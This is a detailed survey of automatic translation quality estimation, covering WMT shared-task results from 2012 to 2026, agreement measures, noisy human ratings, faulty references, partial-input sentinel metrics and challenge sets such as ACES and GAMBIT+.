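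A model's log-probabilities can also fail to drop on unfamiliar input. For the 500 Estonian sentences least like their system's training data, Fomicheva and colleagues found an average log-probability of −0.445, almost identical to the −0.440 for familiar material. The average over repeated runs with dropout did fall, from −0.592 to −0.685, which gave some warning.

Over 60 rounds of training, the translations stopped improving, while the link between the model's probabilities and translation quality weakened. Once a model predicts most of its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training error by becoming more confident.

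*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (Wu, Lei and Monz, 2025) also reports that translation systems usually search for the output with the highest probability, but a more thorough search can find worse translations. Past a certain point, probability and quality are only weakly related.

### Finding the doubtful words

Knowing which words are doubtful would help an editor more than a score for the whole sentence. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared ten signals from inside translation models with the words that people had marked or changed, in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*. They measured average precision, which is high when the words scored as most suspicious are real errors. Random scores get an average precision equal to the share of words that are wrong.

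For translations into Italian and Dutch that six professionals had each edited, random scores reached 0.17, a token's log-probability 0.23, and its variance under dropout 0.26. The professionals' edits averaged only 0.28 when tested against one another's. The best version of xCOMET, which learned from human error marks, reached 0.33. Variance was thus the best internal signal for single words, although it had been among the weakest for whole sentences in 2020.

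But Aya 23, the large language model in the study, has no dropout layers. Its best internal signal was entropy, which scored 0.10, compared with 0.05 for random scores and 0.16 for xCOMET. An editor who relied on entropy would still check many correct words.

### UvA-MT: likelihood as a competition entry

Wu, Lei and Monz tried to make likelihood a better indicator of quality through training. For each source sentence, they collected 16 translations from GPT-4o-mini and scored them with CometKiwi-XXL, a large version of CometKiwi. They then trained a translation model to give the 16 translations likelihoods that correlated with those scores, and to reproduce the best one. Nobody had to rate these translations, but the method still depends indirectly on human ratings, because CometKiwi was trained on them.

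In a test on English-to-German translations from 2022, the model's average log-likelihood agreed with expert ratings better than the standard CometKiwi did. In *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, Wu and Monz (2025) then applied the method to Gemma 3 and entered it in the 2025 competition.

It had the lowest system-level score, 0.466, in the main comparison by Lavie and colleagues, and it scored 0.464 at segment level. CometKiwi scored 0.526 and 0.484, so the earlier advantage had disappeared.

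One problem was that UvA-MT scored its own translations. The same model had competed as a translator in all 16 language directions, as Wu, Meng and colleagues (2025) describe in *UvA-MT’s Participation in the WMT25 General Translation Shared Task*. It produced those translations with beam search, which looks for the output with the highest likelihood under the model, so scoring by likelihood favours them. Wu and Monz noticed in preliminary tests that the model gave its own output much higher scores and warned that this could hurt the entry.

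Self-preference probably doesn't explain everything. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level comparison using only translation systems that were unlikely to have been tuned to automatic metrics. This restriction should have excluded UvA-MT's own translations, since their training relied on CometKiwi scores. Yet UvA-MT's agreement with people fell further, to 0.374, while CometKiwi's rose slightly.

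The entry was better at spotting disastrous translations, those that people scored below 10 out of 100. Only five automatic systems did better on average across the six language pairs in that analysis. Likelihood may therefore be somewhat useful for detecting severe failures, even where it ranks ordinary translations poorly.

### Disagreement and back-translation on a review budget

Users who can't see a model's probabilities have to judge its translation from the text alone. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) tested several ways to do this on Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Few people can check a Pali translation, so they need to know which passages to read first.

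Three language models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3) each translated 15,493 passages into English. Metzger then compared these signals:

- Source novelty measures how rare and unformulaic the Pali wording is, and ignores the translation.
- Disagreement is the distance between one model's translation and the average of the other two, using numerical representations of their meaning.
- Back-translation has GPT-5.5 turn the English back into Pali, and a program measures how much of the original wording returns.
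- Judge scores come from three language models that see only the source and the translation, and rate it with a GEMBA prompt.

Disagreement between systems doesn't reveal a mistake they all make. Comparing a back-translation with the source can penalise a free translation as heavily as a wrong one. In the Italian example, the source is "Non parliamo italiano." The wrong translation "I don't speak Spanish!" might come back as "Non parlo spagnolo!", which shares only "Non" with the source. The acceptable translation "None of us speaks Italian." might come back as "Nessuno di noi parla italiano.", which shares only "italiano".

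To check the signals, Metzger had three language models label a sample of 3,000 translations, this time with an existing English translation to help them. By majority vote, 207 had major errors, such as a reversed meaning or missing essential content. The table shows what share of these a reviewer would find by reading only the translations that each method ranked as riskiest.

| Method | Reading 10% of the sample | Reading 20% of the sample |
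|---|---|---|
| Source novelty and disagreement | 47.3% | 71.0% |
| Back-translation | 46.4% | 67.1% |
| Back-translation, novelty and disagreement | 50.7% | 72.5% |
| Judge models comparable to the translators | 61.4% | 79.2% |
| Stronger judge models | 81.6% | 94.7% |

A reviewer who used the stronger judges to choose 300 translations to read would find 169 of the 207 major errors, compared with about 21 if the 300 were chosen at random. If the reviewer read only 5% of the translations, chosen the same way, they would still find 59.4% of the major errors.

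Back-translation added little to the combination of novelty and disagreement because it mostly caught the same errors. At the 20% budget, it found 139 major errors and the combination found 147, with 128 in common. Disagreement was also weak by itself. Across the whole collection, reading the 20% of passages with the most disagreement would catch an estimated 40.9% of major errors, while choosing them by novelty, which doesn't use the translation, would catch 48.7%. But novelty measures how hard a passage is, not whether a particular translation is wrong, and adding it to the stronger judges' scores made their ranking worse.

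The sample favoured novelty and disagreement, because Metzger deliberately included many translations that these signals had marked as risky, but the judges still beat them. The judges had an advantage too, because the three stronger judge models were the same three that had labelled the errors. These models may miss the same errors, which would make their scores agree with the labels.

For this reason, Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations by hand. For the stronger judges, the chance that a translation with a major error ranked as riskier than one without fell from 0.970 under the models' labels to 0.924 under his. For the weaker judges, it fell from 0.885 to 0.789. Reading the 50 translations (10%) that the stronger judges ranked riskiest now found 43 of the 91 with major errors, or 47.3%. Even a perfect ranking would have found only 55% with 50 picks.

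One person's labels are a limited check, and it is sometimes a matter of judgement whether a translation of a religious text is an error or a defensible reading. Still, the stronger judge models were clearly the best signal under either set of labels. A brief trial with a reduced version of CometKiwi gave almost random rankings, which suggests that a general judge model may be the better choice for a language without rated translations.

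The judges' success depended on their being stronger than the translators. Metzger deliberately chose translators that were capable but not the strongest available. Someone who already translates with the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge, and should expect results closer to those of the weaker panel.

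## Yearly blind comparisons, 2012 to 2026

Metzger's study of Pali relied on labels from three language models and one person. The WMT competitions are a much broader check, because they compare dozens of estimators on the same translations and entrants can't see the human ratings before they submit.

### How the competitions work

WMT calls its competitions shared tasks. The organisers release source texts and machine translations, entrants submit a score for each translation by a fixed deadline, and the organisers compare these scores with human ratings. In 2026, entrants had ten days between the release of the test set and the close of submissions (WMT, 2026).

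WMT ran separate competitions for reference-based metrics and for estimators until it merged them in 2025. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 systems that year, including older baselines and 12 general language models that the organisers prompted. Each team could enter one primary system and two secondary ones, which limited how much it could improve its chances by submitting many variants.

For 2025, a program picked source texts that were likely to be hard to translate, and people rated only the half that the translation systems had translated most differently. This avoids paying annotators to compare near-identical translations, but because the sample isn't random, the results apply more to difficult text than to a translation company's everyday work.

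Small differences between entries may be luck, so the organisers group entries into significance clusters. For each pair of entries, a program repeatedly swaps their results at random and counts how often this produces a gap as large as the real one. The real gap is significant if that happens less than 5% of the time. The organisers then go down the list from the best entry and start a new cluster whenever an entry differs significantly from any in the current cluster. The boundaries can be a little arbitrary. If entries A, B and C finish in that order and only A and C differ significantly, C starts a new cluster even though it doesn't differ significantly from B.

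### From editing effort to error marks, 2012 to 2024

In 2012, the best entries predicted the 1-to-5 editing scores better than the baseline with 17 hand-built features, but not by a wide margin.

Neural networks then changed both the estimators and the translations. The predictor-estimator won the sentence-level task in 2017, and estimators built on cross-lingual encoders took over from 2020. Meanwhile, the translations improved, and their remaining errors became harder for programs to deal with. *Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2024) lists results from a related competition for automatic correction. On English-to-German computing texts in 2018, the output of an older, phrase-based system needed 24.2 edits per 100 words, and the best automatic corrector reduced that number by 6.2. Output from a neural system needed 16.8 edits per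 100 words, and the best corrector reduced that number by 0.4.

In 2021, the organisers tested whether estimators could score language pairs for which nobody had supplied rated examples. They added English to Czech, English to Japanese, Pashto to English and Khmer to English. A cross-lingual encoder makes this possible in principle, because what it learns from rated German translations may carry over to Czech.

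The 2024 competition included a similar test. Entrants had access to examples with MQM error marks for German, but not for Spanish or Hindi. Other test sets used direct assessment, with at least three raters per translation. The organisers scored entries by Spearman's correlation, which compares the order of the estimator's scores with the order of the human scores. The baseline was the 2022 version of CometKiwi, which the organisers used without further training.

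| Translation from English into | Human ratings | CometKiwi (2022) | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | MQM | 0.514 | 0.513 |
| Spanish | MQM | 0.340 | 0.345 |
| Hindi | MQM | 0.441 | 0.412 |
| Hindi | Direct assessment | 0.678 | 0.739 |
| Gujarati | Direct assessment | 0.661 | 0.757 |
| Telugu | Direct assessment | 0.414 | 0.510 |
| Tamil | Direct assessment | 0.592 | 0.683 |

No entry significantly beat the two-year-old baseline on any MQM test set. The newer entries did better on direct assessment, but none led in every language. A team that prompted GPT-4o mini several times and combined its answers got the highest score for Hindi.

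The two Hindi rows show how much a correlation depends on the test. The same version of CometKiwi scored 0.441 in one and 0.678 in the other. The texts, translation models and rating schemes all differed, so we can't tell which mattered most.

### Two measures of agreement

Since 2024, the organisers of the metrics competition have used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well an estimator agrees with human ratings about whole translation systems. For each pair of systems, they calculate how confident one can be that system A is better than system B, once from the human ratings and once from the estimator's scores. The closer the two confidence levels, the higher the pair's score, and the final figure is the average over all pairs.

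If the human ratings give 95% confidence that system A is better, an estimator whose scores give 90% confidence gets 0.95 for this pair, and one whose scores give 20% gets 0.25. If the human ratings are undecided at 50%, an estimator at 90% gets only 0.60, because its scores give more confidence in a difference than the human ratings support. Older measures counted only which system scored higher, so they treated a near-tie like a clear win.

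For individual translations, the 2025 measure was tie-calibrated accuracy. It checks whether an estimator agrees with people about which of two translations of the same source is better, or whether they are tied. Most estimators almost never give two translations the same score, so they would get nearly every pair that people judged tied wrong. The organisers therefore find the threshold that works best for each estimator and count two scores as tied if they differ by less than that.

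For example, suppose people score translations A, B and C at 80, 80 and 60, and an estimator scores them at 0.81, 0.79 and 0.70. The estimator correctly ranks A and B above C, but it also ranks A above B, which people scored equally. If gaps below 0.05 count as ties, it gets all three pairs right.

### 2025: old metrics lead on individual translations

The table shows some of the 2025 results for the 14 language pairs with references. ChrF is a simple metric that counts the short character sequences a translation shares with the reference. YiSi-1 compares learned representations of the words in the two texts.

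| System | Uses a reference | Agreement on systems | Agreement on individual translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER (reference-free) | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GEMBA-v2 | No | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| MetricX-25 (reference-free) | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Baseline that sees only the source | No | 0.509 | 0.193 |

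GPT-4.1 was best at ranking translation systems, yet chrF, a metric from 2015, beat it clearly on individual translations.

The baseline in the last row never sees the translation, so it gives every translation of a source the same score and predicts only ties. Its score of 0.193 therefore implies that people rated about 19% of pairs as equal. Picking a winner by coin flip for every pair would be right about half of the remaining 81%, for a score of roughly 0.40. GPT-4.1's 0.489 and chrF's 0.554 are both better than that, but neither is close to reliable.

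*In the Blind* supports this with a simpler measure. It reports that, on seven of the 2025 language pairs, three leading reference-free estimators agreed with people about which of two translations was better only 56% to 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Lavie and colleagues call the judge models' poor results on individual translations surprising and say they need more analysis. Coarse scoring is probably part of the explanation. A judge model asked for a score from 0 to 100 tends to reuse a few round numbers, which produces many exact ties. Tie calibration can turn near-ties into ties, but it can't split translations that have identical scores. Claude 4 scored only 0.352, which is worse than coin-flipping and hard to explain unless it often gave equal scores to translations that people rated differently. GEMBA-v2 did better than GPT-4.1 even though it used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.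 It combines ten scores for each translation, but it also had the whole document as context, so the averaging may not fully explain its better result.

The quality of the references matters too. When people rated the human reference alongside the machine translations, it ranked alone at the top in five language pairs and around the middle in three others. Lavie and colleagues found that chrF's agreement on systems was 0.152 lower in the pairs with weaker references. GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower, and that of Command R7B, a small judge model, was 0.201 higher. Each group has few language pairs, so other differences between the languages could explain some of this.

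Users who compare translation systems also need to know how large a score difference should be before they act on it. According to Lavie and colleagues, GPT-4.1's average scores for two systems need to differ by 6.1 points before there is an 80% chance that human ratings would show a significant difference. But a gap of 1.5 points is usually enough to pass a significance test on GPT-4.1's own scores. A developer who relied on that test could easily announce an improvement that human raters wouldn't confirm.

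### 2026: judge models lead at both levels

The 2026 competition covered 21 language pairs, eight of which were priorities for teams that couldn't process them all. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its own translation models, reproduces some of the official results for these eight.

| System | Uses a reference | Individual translations | Systems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
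| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET (2022) | Yes | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3.3 70B with a GEMBA-style method | No | 0.510 | 0.884 | 0.697 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | No | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

This time the best judge models, working without a reference, beat chrF on individual translations as well as on systems. The choice of model still matters a lot, since the entry based on Llama 3.3, an older open model, scored below chrF on individual translations.

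The figures for individual translations use a new measure, pairwise difference Pearson, which correlates the differences in human scores between pairs of translations with the differences in the estimator's scores. When people score two translations 20 points apart, an estimator does better by predicting a large gap than a small one, whereas tie-calibrated accuracy would count both as correct. The new measure also doesn't depend on predicting exact ties, which may have helped the judge models.

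The same table in *Hy-MT3* includes TransRubric, Tencent's method, which prompts a judge model to check a translation against a list of criteria. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, it averaged 0.832, which is 0.002 above the top official entry, which uses the same model. Tencent's team ran this comparison after the competition, when the ratings were no longer hidden, so such a small lead is not evidence that the list of criteria helps.

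Entrants now compete on cost as well as accuracy. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland (2026) describes judge-model systems as complex and costly to develop and deploy, and presents an entry that aims for good results on a particular task with cheaper models and prompts.

### Why the yearly scores don't form a trend

Comparing the best score from each year would not measure progress, because the competitions have changed too much.

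| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language pairs | 6 | 16 | 21 (8 priority) |
| Human ratings | Direct assessment or MQM | ESA for 14 pairs, MQM for 2 | Contrastive ESA |
| Measure for individual translations | Spearman correlation | Tie-calibrated accuracy | Pairwise difference Pearson |
| References | None | Written from scratch for 14 pairs | Corrected machine output or machine-made |
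| CometKiwi (2022), individual translations | 0.340 to 0.678 | 0.484 | 0.426 |
| CometKiwi (2022), systems | Not measured | 0.526 | 0.724 |

The same 2022 CometKiwi model served as a baseline each year, so changes in its scores must come from the tests. Between 2025 and 2026, its score for systems rose by almost 0.2, while its score for individual translations fell. Comparing entries within one year is much safer than comparing scores across years. In 2026, for example, CometKiwi scored far below Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same translations, ratings and measures.

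Some comparisons between consecutive years are also reasonable. Zerva and colleagues note that the 2024 direct-assessment tests for Indian languages came from the same sources as the 2023 tests and had similar score distributions. The best results improved for every repeated language pair except English to Tamil.

Even within a single year, the choice of measure can greatly change a system's rank. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) rescored 13 systems that mark errors, using the two 2025 language pairs with MQM ratings. One entry, AutoLQA41, found less than 6% of the errors that people had marked. It came last when they pooled all the errors in the test set before calculating F1, but first when they calculated F1 for each translation and averaged the results.

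The reason is that many translations contain no marked errors, and a system that reports nothing gets a perfect score on all of them. Perrella and colleagues confirmed this by randomly deleting some of the errors that other systems had found, which raised the averaged scores. They recommend pooling the errors, counting each one equally regardless of length, and giving partial credit when two marked spans overlap.

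### How much people disagree

All these measures treat human ratings as correct, but people often disagree about translations. Perrella and colleagues examined four earlier test sets in which three people had marked the errors in each translation. They used one set of marks as the standard and scored the other two against it with their recommended version of F1, then scored four language models the same way. The table shows the best model for each test set.

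| Test set | Human annotators | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2022 | 43.6 and 41.3 | 31.1 |
| English to Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 and 30.0 | 29.9 |
| English to German, 2023 | 36.7 and 38.2 | 32.4 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 39.8 and 42.1 | 40.0 |

People did better than the models on German, but only about as well as the models on the pairs involving Chinese. The low human figures fit the disagreement that Popov and colleagues found among linguists.

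In 2025, Proietti and colleagues had compared scores instead of marked errors on the same ratings, and found that automatic systems consistently matched or beat the human annotators. Perrella and colleagues suggest that scores hide some mistakes. If a model misses a real major error and reports a false one elsewhere, its total penalty is unchanged, but the marks show both mistakes. So estimators may have reached human level at scoring translations but not at finding errors.

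Many translations in the 2025 ESA data have two sets of ratings, which could provide further evidence, but Perrella and colleagues warn that the two sets are not guaranteed to come from different people. If the same person sometimes rated a translation twice, agreement between raters will look higher than it is.

Tencent's team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. According to *Hy-MT3*, the ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When the team ran TransRubric ten times, its scores varied by only 3.3 points, and *Hy-MT3* concludes that it is far more consistent than people. But this compares ten people with ten runs of one system, and a system that made the same mistake on every run would have a standard deviation of zero.

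### What noisy ratings do to a correlation

Noise in human ratings lowers the correlation that even an excellent estimator can achieve. If the annotators' errors are random and unrelated to the estimator's, the effect, which statisticians call attenuation, is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings)

Reliability is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from real differences in quality. If an estimator would correlate at 0.9 with perfect ratings, and the actual ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.6, or about 0.70. Averaging the scores of two equally reliable annotators raises the reliability to 0.75 and the same estimator's correlation to about 0.78.

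Reliability also depends on how much the translations differ in quality. In Tencent's test, the variance between annotators was about 286. If the real quality of a set of translations has a standard deviation of 21 points, its variance is 441 (21²), and the reliability of one annotator's scores is 441 ÷ (441 + 286), or about 0.61. If translation systems improve until real quality has a standard deviation of only 10 points, reliability falls to 100 ÷ (100 + 286), or 0.26. Even a perfect estimator would then have a correlation of just 0.51 with those scores. Low correlations on strong translation systems may partly reflect noise in the ratings rather than poor estimators.

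The formula can't explain every weak result. It applies to correlations and not directly to measures like soft pairwise accuracy. Noise in the ratings lowers every estimator's correlation by the same proportion, so it can't explain a large gap between two estimators tested on the same ratings. If annotators and estimators share a bias, such as a preference for fluent wording, their agreement will be too high.

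Contrastive ESA, the method behind the 2026 ratings, removes one source of noise, which is that some annotators are stricter than others. A lenient annotator might give three translations 90, 80 and 60, while a strict one gives the same three 70, 60 and 40. Each score differs by 20 points, but the gaps between translations are identical. If different annotators rate different systems, a difference in strictness can look like a difference in quality. When one annotator rates the translations side by side, that annotator's strictness cancels out of the comparison. WMT's 2026 measure therefore compares only translations that appeared on the same screen.

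People who see translations together can still disagree about what counts as an error. A mediocre translation may also look better to them next to two bad ones. That would matter little to someone choosing the best of the three, but more to someone who needs a fixed cut-off for accepting a translation.

### Errors in the references

Human translations may not be a safe standard, even though reference-based metrics did well in 2025. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined how WMT's annotators rated human references alongside machine translations. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. That year it was second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish. English to German had two references, which came sixth and ninth of 19.

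Between 19% and 87% of reference segments had at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. These shares partly reflect how strict the annotators were and how many of them checked each segment. Three people checked each segment for English to Chinese in 2022, which had one of the two highest shares, 86%. Many of the marked errors concern style, which annotators rarely treat as a major error.

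Kim and colleagues tested how metrics react to a faulty reference. They took references that people had corrected and damaged them in seven ways, such as adding a sentence, reversing a "not" or swapping a name, then checked whether the score of an unchanged translation went down. For most kinds of damage, it almost always did. The main exception was swapped names, which raised the score in 23% of cases for MetricX-24 and 27% for xCOMET, two newer metrics that can use the source as well as the reference.

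The chrF score rose in 98% of cases, by an average of 43 points, a much more extreme result that is hard to believe. Changing a name in the reference should normally reduce its overlap with a translation that has the right name, and one name is rarely long enough to move the score that far. The references with swapped names may have differed from the originals in some other way, in which case the figures for the newer metrics would be doubtful too.

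Kim and colleagues also looked for the effect in real errors. They scored one of the English-to-German references against the other, using only 288 segments where the first had no marked errors. Its average chrF was 59.9 where the second reference was also clean and 52.2 where the second was flawed. But the average score from CometKiwi, which doesn't use references, also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895. The segments with flawed references may be harder, so this test doesn't show how much of the drop in chrF the errors caused.

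For 2026, WMT stopped supplying references written from scratch. *In the Blind* describes how a team made references by machine for 16 language pairs, generating up to 26 translations of each document and choosing among them with reference-free estimators. The team tested these references on 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, using chrF to rank 30 translation systems against each kind of reference. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 for the machine-made references and 0.82 for the human translations.

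The machine-made references therefore worked about as well as the human ones for ranking systems, at least with chrF, but they were less fair to individual systems. GPT-5.5, which had produced 23% of the references, got the highest chrF but came eighth in the human ratings. Annotators rated the references from strong general models within two points of the best competing systems, but rated those from smaller, translation-specialised models 14 to 17 points below those systems.

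## Tests with altered sources and translations

An estimator can agree with human ratings without comparing a translation with its source. Hard sentences tend to get worse translations, and bad translations often read badly, so an estimator that used only the source or only the translation could still be right quite often. To find out what an estimator relies on, researchers withhold or change one of its inputs and see how its scores change.

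### Estimators that see only one text

In *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) used the BERT language model to build estimators that predicted how much of each translation an editor had changed, using data from the 2018 and 2019 competitions. The full version learned from both the source and the translation, another from the source alone and a third from the translation alone. The table gives the correlation between the full version's predictions and the actual editing rates, and the share of that correlation each of the other versions reached.

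| Test set | Translation system | Both texts | Source alone | Translation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, 2018 | Statistical | 0.697 | 62% | 81% |
| English–Czech, 2018 | Statistical | 0.609 | 88% | 96% |
| English–German, 2018 | Statistical | 0.597 | 71% | 100% |
| English–German, 2018 | Neural | 0.456 | 93% | 88% |
| English–Latvian, 2018 | Statistical | 0.509 | 83% | 94% |
| English–Latvian, 2018 | Neural | 0.621 | 69% | 77% |
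| English–German, 2019 | Neural | 0.423 | 95% | 91% |
| English–Russian, 2019 | Neural | 0.439 | 75% | 96% |

In five of the eight test sets, estimators given only the translation reached at least 90% of the correlation they reached with both the source and the translation. The source-only results are stranger, because those estimators reached correlations of 0.33 to 0.54 without being given the translations they were rating.

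For example, suppose people score the translations of three easy sentences 95, 90 and 85, and the translations of three hard ones 60, 50 and 40. An estimator that predicts 90 for every easy sentence and 50 for every hard one has a correlation of 0.95 with the human scores. But it would give a perfect and a terrible translation of the same sentence the same score.

The data also came from narrow subject areas. The English-to-German sentences were from IT material and included many repetitive instructions about what to click. The word "klicken" (click) appeared in 13% of the German translations, and 83% of those needed almost no editing. An estimator could improve its predictions on this data just by associating that word with good translations, but this would not help it judge translations of a novel or a contract.

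Bad translations were scarce too, so an estimator could keep its average error low while rarely predicting one. In the 2019 English-to-German test set, 15.8% of translations needed heavy editing, with an editing rate above 30%, but the estimator identified only 14.5% of these. It predicted a rate that high for just 2.3% of the whole test set, which implies that nearly all its warnings were right.

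Sun and colleagues then paired translations with unrelated sources and labelled every pair as needing a complete rewrite. They report correlations close to zero and conclude that the estimators can't judge adequacy. This result is hard to interpret because a correlation is undefined when all the labels are the same, so the test must have differed from its description. The experiments with missing inputs are better evidence.

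To address these problems, they collected the Wikipedia data that Fomicheva and colleagues used in their 2020 comparison of confidence signals. It covers more varied topics and has direct assessments instead of editing rates. In one of its English-to-Chinese translations, "figurehead" became "statue". An editor would need to change only one word, but the annotators gave the translation 24 points out of 100.

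### Sentinels

WMT now deliberately includes partial-input models in its competitions. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced them as "sentinel metrics", which lack information needed for a fair judgement. If a sentinel ranks well, the competition may be rewarding something other than the ability to compare a translation with its source. The 2024 competition had three sentinels: one received only the source, one only the translation and one only the reference. All three were trained on human ratings collected between 2017 and 2022.

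Their rank depends on how the organisers measure agreement. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) compares four measures of agreement on individual translations. The source-only sentinel ranked 13th under one of them and 25th under the other three, with a correlation of exactly zero under two. Such a model can do well if a measure compares translations of easy sentences with translations of hard ones, but not if it compares only translations of the same source, as Perrella and colleagues recommended and as WMT's 2025 measure does.

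This doesn't prevent the translation-only sentinel from scoring the more fluent of two translations higher. According to Lavie and colleagues, it averaged 0.533 across the two levels of agreement on the 14 language pairs with references in 2025, compared with 0.505 for CometKiwi, which also uses the source. On individual translations, the sentinel's 0.494 was slightly above GPT-4.1's 0.489, although GPT-4.1 was far better at ranking systems. In the 2024 metrics competition, the sentinel also scored higher than CometKiwi, 0.650 to 0.640.

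This does not necessarily mean that CometKiwi ignores the source. The two models start from different encoders, and the sentinel was trained on more recent ratings. Fluency is also evidence of accuracy, since a weak translation system tends to make errors in both.

Tuning also doesn't explain why the sentinel did better than CometKiwi. Developers had tuned some of the competing translation systems to metrics like CometKiwi, which would make CometKiwi's scores less informative. But in the system-level comparison without those systems, the sentinel's lead grew from 0.046 to 0.133.

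The result shows that an estimator can score about 0.5 in this competition without using the source, so CometKiwi's score is not evidence that it compares source and translation well. Tests with errors that can be detected only by checking the translation against the source provide better evidence.

### Challenge sets by type of error

A challenge set is a test built to expose a particular weakness. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025) describe the largest one for translation accuracy, ACES, in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*. It has 36,476 examples from 146 language pairs, covering 68 types of error. Each example contains a source, a reference, a better translation and a worse one. An estimator gets everything except the reference and succeeds if it scores the better translation higher. Random scoring would succeed about half the time.

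The table shows how some of these pairs differ.

| What the test checks | Better translation | Worse translation |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | "Nov." for November | "August" |
| Units | "30.5 metres" for 100 feet | "100 metres" |
| Certainty | "might" | "will" |
| Word order | "apple pie and fried chicken" | "chicken pie and fried apple" |
| Invented detail | "animal" for the German "Hund" (dog) | "labrador" |
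| Implied facts | "died" for someone who was murdered | "was attacked" |
| Untranslated text | A translation | A copy of the source |

To test for additions and omissions, the researchers used a program that inserts or removes whole phrases. To test for larger changes of meaning, they took pairs of sentences that share much of their wording but contradict each other or differ in meaning, and used one as a wrong translation of the other.

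The tests of names and numbers have three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the worse translation is acceptable except for a changed name or number. At the hardest, it matches the reference except for that change, while the better translation has the right name or number but very different wording. Metrics that reward similarity to the reference can therefore score the worse translation higher. An estimator avoids this problem because it doesn't use a reference, but it still has to check the name or number against the source and disregard harmless differences in wording.

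Moghe and colleagues tested 47 metrics and estimators from the 2022 and 2023 competitions. None was best for every type of error, and most made too little use of the source. Systems that mark errors also did poorly at identifying which words were wrong, with the best reaching an F1 of 26.9.

Some of the failures follow from how estimators work. Many rely on encoders that produce similar representations for sentences with the same meaning, whatever the language. Suppose a translation system should translate "Non parliamo italiano." into English but returns it unchanged. The output has the same meaning as the source, so an estimator that compares only meanings will give it an excellent score. The same design can make it hard to detect when a translation is in a closely related language instead of the right one.

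Moghe and colleagues also prompted language models from three families to score the ACES translations. Without a reference, every model had a negative correlation in every category of error, meaning it usually failed to prefer the better translation. Even metrics that only count overlapping text did better, though they used a reference. The models date from early 2024 or before, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

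### Irrelevant endings and gendered job titles

Four research teams built challenge sets for the 2025 competition, and Lavie and colleagues summarise the results. One of these sets, CoDrift, contains 3,326 translations that begin accurately and continue with fluent but irrelevant text. For example, an accurate translation of "Take one tablet each morning" might go on to discuss the history of the drug. A language model wrote the endings, and the researchers varied their length and how close they were to the original topic. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave such translations high scores.

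This failure matters more as translation systems increasingly use general language models, which sometimes add unrequested text. The translation-only sentinel would be especially vulnerable because, without the source, it can't detect that half of a fluent paragraph was added.

GAMBIT+ tests for gender bias with sources that mention a person's job but not their gender. Each source has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise identical. For instance, "The engineer arrived early" could become "El ingeniero llegó temprano" or "La ingeniera llegó temprano" in Spanish. Both are correct, so an estimator should give them nearly the same score.

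The set covers three source languages (English, Turkish and Finnish) and 11 target languages, with over 8,500 sources for each combination. All ten estimators and metrics analysed scored the two versions significantly differently, but with so many examples even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference is more informative. The average normalised gap was below 4% for Polycand and related systems, over 70% for rankedCOMET (a version of COMET with rescaled scores) and over 100% for UvA-MT.

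Most of the systems scored the masculine version higher overall, but often scored the feminine one higher for nurses, midwives and cleaners. UvA-MT's large gap makes sense because the system scores a translation by its likelihood. If "la ingeniera" is rarer than "el ingeniero" in a model's training text, the model will tend to assign it a lower likelihood, even though it is just as accurate. Estimators trained on human ratings can pick up similar associations, but Polycand's results show that the gap can be small.

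A smaller set, MSLC25, tests unusual inputs such as empty translations and mixed-language text. Some estimators also gave these inputs unexpected scores. A developer can handle empty translations with a simple rule, but only after noticing the problem.

### Changing the source under a good translation

ACES changes the translation. In their 2026 experiment, Gain and colleagues instead kept a good translation from ACES fixed and gave COMET an unrelated source or reference. They also tested xCOMET and MetricX-24, using 6,902 examples in 14 language directions. All three systems received a reference as well as the source.

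| System | Average score with original inputs | Source replaced | Reference replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (higher is better) | 0.882 | 0.840 | 0.446 |
| xCOMET (higher is better) | 0.846 | 0.438 | 0.236 |
| MetricX-24 (lower is better) | 3.23 | 12.47 | 15.59 |

COMET's score fell in 98% of cases when the source was wrong, but the average drop was only about a tenth of the drop for a wrong reference. Translations that had nothing to do with their source still averaged 0.840, which would look reassuring to most users. The wrong source had a much stronger effect on xCOMET and MetricX-24 scores. xCOMET may be more sensitive to the source because it was trained to mark errors as well as score translations, though it differs from COMET in other ways too.

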